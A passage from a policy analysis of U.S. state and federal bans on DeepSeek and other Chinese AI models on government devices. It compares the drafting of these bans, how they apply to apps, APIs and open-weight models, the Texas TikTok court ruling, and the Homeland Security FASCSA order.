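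Oregon, also among the 17, did pass a law on foreign AI. Plural Policy's *HB 3936* (2025) shows that the bill originally covered AI from any company incorporated abroad, which would have included British and Canadian firms. Lawmakers narrowed it to "covered vendors", and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to HB 3936* (2025) names six such vendors, including ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent, but not DeepSeek. Unless Oregon has since added DeepSeek, the law does not cover the company's chatbot. A fair count is therefore 14 statewide bans, or 17 if North Carolina, Oregon and Nevada all turn out to have one.

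Georgia's lawmakers tried and failed to ban DeepSeek by statute. *Senate Bill 104* would have banned AI from any company "associated with the People's Republic of China". BillTrack50's *GA SB104* (2025) lists the bill as dead on April 2, 2026. Governor Brian Kemp had already banned DeepSeek through a Georgia Technology Authority memo, which WSB-TV (2025) describes.

An early version of Kansas's bill prohibited any application that let users reach a banned AI platform. Representative Nick Hoheisel, the bill's sponsor, removed that clause because it might have outlawed web browsers, Startland News reports, and the House passed the bill 95 to 27. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had opposed it at a hearing in February, according to the Kansas Legislature's *HB 2313 Committee Minutes and Testimony* (2025). Governor Laura Kelly, a Democrat, approved it on April 8, and it took effect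 on July 1, 2025.

### From one company to a class

Virginia's ban is the simplest. The governor's Executive Order 46, *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025), covers the DeepSeek app and any other application developed by Hangzhou DeepSeek. Because the order names the developer, it avoids the federal bill's uncertainty over High-Flyer's ownership. State employees may not use these applications on government-issued devices, and contractors may not use them on equipment the state owns or leases. The only exception is for public safety.

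Virginia's order is stricter about networks than the federal bill. It bars everyone from using DeepSeek on state-run wireless networks, including students on personal laptops using campus Wi-Fi. The federal TikTok guidance required agencies to block traffic only from their own equipment. But Virginia's order applies only to "applications" that DeepSeek developed, so it does not clearly cover another company's software running DeepSeek's open-weight model.

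Texas keeps a list of banned apps, which the governor can extend without a new law. In January 2025, Governor Abbott added DeepSeek, RedNote, Lemon8 and the trading apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. The ban also covers contractors and personal devices used for work, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025).

Abbott added 26 more names on January 26, 2026, after a threat assessment by the state's new cybersecurity agency, Texas Cyber Command. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) includes several of DeepSeek's main Chinese rivals, among them Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai). It also includes the clothing retailer Shein and the battery maker CATL. For almost a year before that, Abbott's additions in response to Chinese AI had included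 DeepSeek but none of these AI rivals, whose products raise much the same concerns about data.

Alabama's policies ban DeepSeek and Manus by name and set out how officials should identify and block other software linked to countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The policies, described in Government Technology's *2 More States Ban DeepSeek From State Devices, Citing Risks*, allow exceptions for law enforcement and essential government services.

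Kansas went further and wrote a class into law. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* prohibits state devices and networks from accessing two kinds of AI model:

- DeepSeek's, including those of its subsidiaries and successors.
- Any model "controlled, directly or indirectly, by a country of concern", meaning China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

The Kansas law covers models as well as apps, so it appears to apply to a copy of DeepSeek running on a Kansas agency's own server.

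The Kansas class is probably narrower than it looks. It includes only models that a country controls, and it is not obvious that China controls a model made by a private company such as Moonshot AI. The same act's separate ban on foreign genetic sequencers explicitly covers any company "domiciled within a foreign adversary", but the legislature did not use that test for AI. A Kansas agency that wanted to use a Chinese model other than DeepSeek could therefore reasonably argue that the ban does not cover it, though China's power to compel its companies to cooperate would be a good counterargument.

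A test based on location avoids this problem. *An Act Restraining State and Local Governmental Use*, a model bill that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) drafted for state lawmakers, would ban any software or AI tool owned by an entity located in a foreign adversary nation. West Virginia's *Data Protection Act*, a 2026 bill, uses nearly the same wording.

### The Texas university case

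On July 13, 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, challenged the Texas TikTok ban in court on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include professors at Texas public universities. The coalition argued that the ban violated the First Amendment by preventing these professors from studying and teaching about TikTok. It wanted Texas to exempt its members until the state gave them another adequate way to do that work, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott*. One member, a professor at the University of North Texas, had suspended research projects and could no longer assign some classwork, according to the Free Speech Center's *Federal judge upholds Texas TikTok ban on state-owned devices*.

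The outcome depended on which legal standard applied. The coalition saw the ban as a restraint on the speech of public employees, which a state has to justify more fully. Judge Robert Pitman instead treated the state's devices and networks as a "nonpublic forum", meaning government property not open for public expression. A restriction there must be reasonable given the property's purpose and must not target a viewpoint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Texas's Ban on TikTok Use by Government Employees on Government Computers Upheld* reproduces much of the ruling.

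Pitman found that the ban met both conditions. It applied to every state employee, and professors could still use TikTok on personal devices that stayed off state networks. He also found that Texas did not have to wait for proof that TikTok had misused data. The coalition objected that Texas had not banned other social media apps, but Pitman counted that in the state's favor because it kept the ban narrow. He dismissed the case on December 11, 2023.

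The same reasoning would probably protect a DeepSeek ban at a public university, although Pitman's ruling does not bind other courts. The devices are still state property, and the evidence that the app sends data to China is stronger than it was for TikTok. But someone who studies AI models would have a better case than the TikTok researchers did. A professor can watch TikTok on a personal phone, but DeepSeek's largest models need servers that few individuals own. A model on a university's own server can also run without sending data to China, so the privacy concern that Pitman accepted would not justify banning it. The state would have to rely on other risks, such as the model's weak security, and might still win because the ban only has to be reasonable.

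Pitman counted the narrowness of the TikTok ban in its favor, so broader bans could also lose some of that support. Some governors have given reasons that sound like objections to a viewpoint. The Office of the Louisiana Governor justified its order partly by citing "covert propaganda manipulation", which a challenger could use as evidence that the state was suppressing speech it disliked. But Louisiana also cited the transfer of personal data, and a court could uphold the order on that ground.

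In practice, a researcher's freedom depends more on a ban's exceptions than on the First Amendment. Texas A&M's *Texas Prohibited Technologies* (2024) allowed research with a banned technology if the project required it and the university had approved a plan to protect its data and networks. The 2023 statute has narrower exceptions, but it covers only social media. The Texas A&M University System's *Updated Prohibited Tech Guidance* (2025) therefore does not mark DeepSeek as covered by that statute, so a professor there may find it easier to get permission to study DeepSeek than TikTok. The guidance also noted that the state had not clarified whether its ban included DeepSeek's open-source model, which is what an AI researcher would most need to know.

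Kansas allows exceptions for law enforcement and cybersecurity investigations but not for research in general, while the federal bill would at least exempt security researchers. The Kansas law probably covers public universities, since it applies to any state "institution". The Louisiana governor's order says that programs like DeepSeek "have no place in our universities".

### Compliance and enforcement

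Most of the available evidence concerns instructions and technical blocks. Virginia gave employees one day to delete DeepSeek and agencies one week to confirm compliance in writing. Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia bans DeepSeek app and web access* (2025) says the university restricted the apps and websites on its networks. The Texas A&M system began blocking the web addresses of all six newly banned products. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) includes DeepSeek among its banned developers.

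None of these documents measures whether state employees obeyed the bans, though the Treasury's inspectors did check compliance at the IRS. Neither Virginia's order nor the Kansas law requires an independent audit or sets a penalty.

Texas agencies face a further difficulty because their ban covers the subsidiaries and affiliates of listed companies. Texas A&M noted in 2024 that the state had not defined either term. The university decided that it had no duty to investigate who owned a supplier, but had to act once someone told it of a connection.

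## Criticism of banning one app at a time, and the alternatives

The TikTok act and the DeepSeek bill each ban one named product, so the next worrying product needs a new measure. Some critics of this app-by-app method support the DeepSeek bill but want further measures.

### New products

John Moolenaar, a cosponsor of the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, also supports a broader ban. When the Homeland Security order became public in October 2026, the House Select Committee on China published a statement in which he promoted his own No Adversarial AI Act. He said it would build on the order "by banning all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems".

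The order names only one Chinese AI developer, DeepSeek, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. National security officials have also worried about Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. An employee who loses access to DeepSeek could switch to Kimi unless the agency had blocked it too, and Moonshot has the same legal duty as DeepSeek to help Chinese intelligence.

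Defenders of named bans can reply that they are clear, easy for both parties to support and, at least for governors, quick. Texas banned DeepSeek before anyone had introduced a bill in Congress. But Hawley's TikTok bill took 33 months to become law, and the DeepSeek bill, introduced in February 2025, has still not passed.

Broader bans have cross-party support, as named bans do, so that support is not a reason to prefer named bans. The No Adversarial AI Act, a broader bill, has sponsors from both parties and, like the DeepSeek bill, is stuck in committee.

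The best of the three replies is that a named ban is clear. Anyone can recognize DeepSeek's app and delete it, whereas a ban on Chinese-controlled software requires someone to find out who controls each supplier. Texas A&M had trouble doing this for the "affiliates" on the Texas list. But a named ban is this clear only about the product in its title, and it becomes much less clear once the company releases something else.

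### Other apps that collect the same data

Some of Homeland Security's reasons for removing DeepSeek concern Chinese law, but Johnson noted that others, such as privacy and mass data collection, could apply to American AI models too. A ban on one chatbot also does nothing about data brokers.

The best reply is that it matters who receives the data. Beijing can legally demand data from DeepSeek, but it has no comparable power over a company whose staff and servers are all in the United States. Removing the riskiest recipient is worthwhile even if others remain. This is a good reason to treat DeepSeek differently from American chatbots, but not from Kimi or Qwen, whose makers are also Chinese.

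An agency could avoid much of the problem by allowing only the chatbots it has approved. That rule would cover every other chatbot without listing them, and it would also stop employees from pasting tax records into an American service with poor data protection. Regulating data brokers would still require a privacy law.

### An app ban and an open-weight model

How well a ban on an "application or service" works depends on the product. TikTok is a service that one company runs. DeepSeek is too, but it is also a set of files that anyone can download. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an analysis from an automated news site, notes that Homeland Security's order never uses the word "weights", the usual name for a model's trained parameters. The DeepSeek bill doesn't either. The text published by the U.S. Congress covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or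 service" from High-Flyer or a company it owns.

**The phone app.** The bill covers this by name, and agencies would have to remove it.

It is doubtful that the DeepSeek bill covers DeepSeek's website. The TikTok act applies to a "service", which plainly includes a website, but the DeepSeek bill applies to an "application" and uses "service" only for successors. A website also leaves nothing on a computer to remove. OMB dealt with this for TikTok by telling agencies to block the traffic, and it could do so again. The Commerce Department explicitly included websites when it banned DeepSeek from its own devices in early 2025. In a message quoted in Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, it told staff not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek".

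DeepSeek also sells access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send text to DeepSeek's servers and receive the answer. The bill probably misses this, because no DeepSeek app is involved and a service that already exists is hard to call a "successor". This is the most serious gap, because the text still goes to China and a program can send thousands of documents in the time an employee takes to type one question.

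The bill does not cover an agency that runs a downloaded copy of the model on servers rented from an American company, because High-Flyer supplies no application or service in that case. This is the right result if the concern is data, since the prompts never reach DeepSeek. But it leaves a gap if the concern is that hackers can easily hijack the model, because a downloaded copy has the same weakness.

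A company can fine-tune DeepSeek's model on its own material, such as tax rulings, and release the result under a new name. The bill does not cover the new model either. The extra training might or might not fix the original's weak security, and an agency would have to test the new model to find out.

A help-desk tool that an agency buys from a vendor might run DeepSeek's weights on American servers or send every query to DeepSeek through the API. The bill covers neither version, although only the second sends data to China, and the agency may not know which one it has bought.

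The open-weights objection to the bill is therefore only partly right. The sponsors argued mainly that government data could reach DeepSeek, which gave them little reason to ban a copy of the model running on a server in Virginia. Leaving out the API was a bigger mistake. OMB could try to fix this by reading "application" broadly, but it would be safer for Congress to cover any product that sends government data to DeepSeek.

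### Who owns DeepSeek and TikTok

The bill's successor clause is supposed to stop DeepSeek from escaping the ban with a new app by covering later products from "High Flyer or an entity owned by High Flyer". But if Liang Wenfeng's partnership holds 99 percent of DeepSeek, as the House committee reported, High-Flyer has at most 1 percent, far less than the controlling stake that the Justice Department took "owned" to mean in the TikTok act.

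If DeepSeek replaced its chatbot with an app under another name, the clause would not clearly cover the new app, but it would cover a chatbot from High-Flyer, which nobody is worried about. OMB might still apply the clause to the new app because its purpose is obvious, but the sponsors could fix the wording in one line by naming the developer, as the Governor of Virginia did.

With TikTok, Congress named the right owner, ByteDance, which then sold control of the American version. Under the Justice Department's opinion of July 2026, the act no longer covers that version. It would still apply to a version that ByteDance controls, which could matter to an embassy employee who downloads the app abroad.

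The White House opened a TikTok account in August 2025, before that opinion was issued and five months before the joint venture took over, when ByteDance still owned the app outright. An account alone does not break the act, which concerns equipment, and staff could have posted from a non-government phone. But OMB maintained in its dispute with the IRS that the rules cover any device used for an agency's work. If so, the White House needed an exception, and a publicity account does not fit easily under any of the three in the act. The White House might answer that the president's staff are not an "executive agency" under the act.

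The July opinion settles the matter for the new TikTok if the agency agrees, but it does not explain the five months before January 2026. The episode also shows a limit of the template that better drafting would not fix, because the act relies on the executive branch to enforce a ban on itself.

### The Homeland Security order

While the DeepSeek bill sat in committee, the executive branch used its existing power under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) to issue an order against Acronis AG. The act grew out of a 2017 directive in which the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. It created a standing procedure for such orders, so the government does not have to wait for Congress to name each company.

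The procedure starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which can take referrals from inside or outside the government, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The council reviews the evidence and recommends whether to exclude a supplier from purchases, remove its products, or both. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.

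Nobody issued a FASCSA order until 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. The order took effect on July 11 but did not become public until September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

The DeepSeek order took even longer to appear. It carries a release date of July 24, 2026, and the Federal Register published it on October 20, 88 days later. (Johnson gives June 26 as the date of Secretary Mullin's letter, but Bot Mutiny and The Stochastic Parrot both report July 24 as the date printed on the order.)

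The order requires civilian agencies to do two things:

- **Stop buying.** Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement at once. This includes lists of approved products and online marketplaces.
- **Remove.** They must take those products off their systems immediately or seek an exception. The same applies to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

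It leaves out the agencies' national security systems and compartmented systems, which hold some of the most closely guarded intelligence. The December 2025 defense act had already dealt with DeepSeek on many such systems.

Exceptions are harder to get under the process Bot Mutiny describes than under the TikTok rules, which let an agency head grant them. An agency must apply in writing with a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, decides whether to grant the exception. Bot Mutiny describes no standing exception for researchers like the one in the DeepSeek bill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so it would presumably need permission to run such tests on its own systems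 again.

Agencies had 60 days from the order's "issuance" to apply. If that means July 24, which fits the word better, the window closed on September 22, four weeks before the order was published. If it means the publication date, the window would stay open until December 19. Agencies could have received the order privately in July, but a vendor whose product contained DeepSeek might have learned of it only after its customers had lost the chance to apply.

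The order's definition is much broader than the bill's, and the same six products come out differently:

| Product | Where prompts go | DeepSeek bill | Homeland Security order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's phone app | DeepSeek, in China | Covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek's website | DeepSeek, in China | Unclear | Probably covered |
| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek, in China | Probably not covered | Covered |
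| Weights on an American cloud | The cloud company | Not covered | Probably covered |
| A model fine-tuned from the weights | Whoever runs it | Not covered | Probably covered |
| A vendor's product built on DeepSeek | Depends on the product | Not covered | Covered, within unclear limits |

The order avoids the High-Flyer problem by naming DeepSeek and adding its affiliates. The Stochastic Parrot found three versions of the company's name in the order, including "DeepSeek AG". "AG" is a suffix for German and Swiss companies, so it may be left over from the Acronis AG order.

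The order probably covers downloaded models, even though it never mentions weights. Homeland Security warned that "the models themselves" might contain malware, which makes little sense if the order concerns only the app. It also discussed "DeepSeek-hosted instances" separately, which suggests that the drafters knew other companies host the models. A careful agency would assume that it must remove a copy on an American cloud.

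The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is much harder to apply, because the order does not define "implementations". A help-desk tool that runs on DeepSeek's model surely qualifies. But a programmer who asks DeepSeek to write part of an accounting program has also "developed" it "using" DeepSeek, even if the finished program contains no AI. The phrase might also cover a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers. If the phrase is read that broadly, the order would cover products that no agency could identify by inspecting them. Homeland Security probably meant products that contain or call a DeepSeek model, and it could remove the doubt by publishing a sentence that says so.

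A second undefined word, "use," affects contractors. The standard contract clause for FASCSA orders forbids them to provide or "use" a banned product in performing the contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. After the Acronis order, the National Law Review warned that contractors had to guess what counted as use. The contractor bill from Senators Cassidy and Rosen would ban the use of DeepSeek for federal work by statute. The FASCSA clause now covers much of what the bill would, and the bill would not help with the next company because it applies only to DeepSeek.

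### The No Adversarial AI Act

Moolenaar's preferred alternative, the No Adversarial AI Act, is a class-based ban or something close to one. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version on June 25, 2025. It covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act*.

Under the U.S. Senate text of the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), the Federal Acquisition Security Council would have 60 days to list any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary" and would update the list at least every 180 days. A company could have its product removed by certifying that it did not belong on the list, if the council agreed.

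The bill's test for companies is far better than the High-Flyer clause. It covers any company based in or organized under the laws of a listed country, any company in which such owners hold at least 20 percent, and anyone under their direction or control. DeepSeek would meet this test no matter who owned its shares, and so would Moonshot AI, which might escape the narrower test in the Kansas law.

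The drafters did not use this test for the list, where it matters most. They defined "foreign adversary" as the country and "foreign adversary entity" as the wider group that includes companies, but used the narrower term for the list. Read literally, the text would have the council list only AI that a government had made. The sponsors cannot want that, and a small amendment would fix it, but the mistake shows that class-based bans can have drafting problems too.

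The bill is also weaker than its supporters suggest. Moolenaar describes it as a ban, but the Senate text requires agencies only to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" the AI on the list. An agency could review a Chinese model, decide to keep it, and still comply. If an agency did exclude a product, its head could still approve exceptions for research, testing and evaluation, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, or to protect mission-critical work. Each exception would require written notice to OMB and committees in both chambers.

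A properly drafted list would cover a model that DeepSeek developed wherever it ran, including on an American cloud. It is less certain whether the list would cover a version that an American company had fine-tuned, because DeepSeek developed most of that model but the American company produced the final version. The 20 percent ownership test does not help, because the question is who made the model. Any class-based ban on AI will need a rule for such cases, and the bill has none.

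The House version, H.R. 4142, was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act*. Raja Krishnamoorthi had tried to attach the same list to a larger bill through the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. In October 2026, Moolenaar was still using the words "if passed" when referring to H.R. 4142. Like the DeepSeek bill, H.R. 4142 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

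### Public evidence and outside checks

Critics of broad executive lists usually object that officials can add a company based on evidence the public never sees, and that there are few ways to undo the decision. A statute at least requires members of Congress to sponsor and vote on a public text.

The DeepSeek order gives this objection some support. The council can rely on non-public information, and its rules provide only limited recourse once an official has issued an order, according to Inside Government Contracts. The public did not see the DeepSeek order for almost three months, and the evidence for the malware warning was research on an iPhone app.

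The power can also be used against American companies. A federal appeals court has backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic, an American AI developer, from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that the court relied on a broad reading of the 2018 act, and warned that contractors might become more careful about airing disputes with the department. The case shows that courts review these decisions, but that companies cannot count on them to read the power narrowly. Doing the same by statute would have required majorities in both chambers to vote against a named American company.

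Still, Congress does not necessarily examine a named ban carefully. The TikTok act passed inside a spending package without a separate House vote, and the sponsors of the DeepSeek bill did not wait for their classified briefing. A statute reliably adds only publicity, and an executive list could provide most of that too. The No Adversarial AI Act would require OMB to publish the list, though only by day 180, three months after agencies would have to start acting on it. Homeland Security could have published its order on the day it took effect, along with any unclassified evidence. It is hard to see what the delay protected when the company's app was already on public ban lists in a dozen states.
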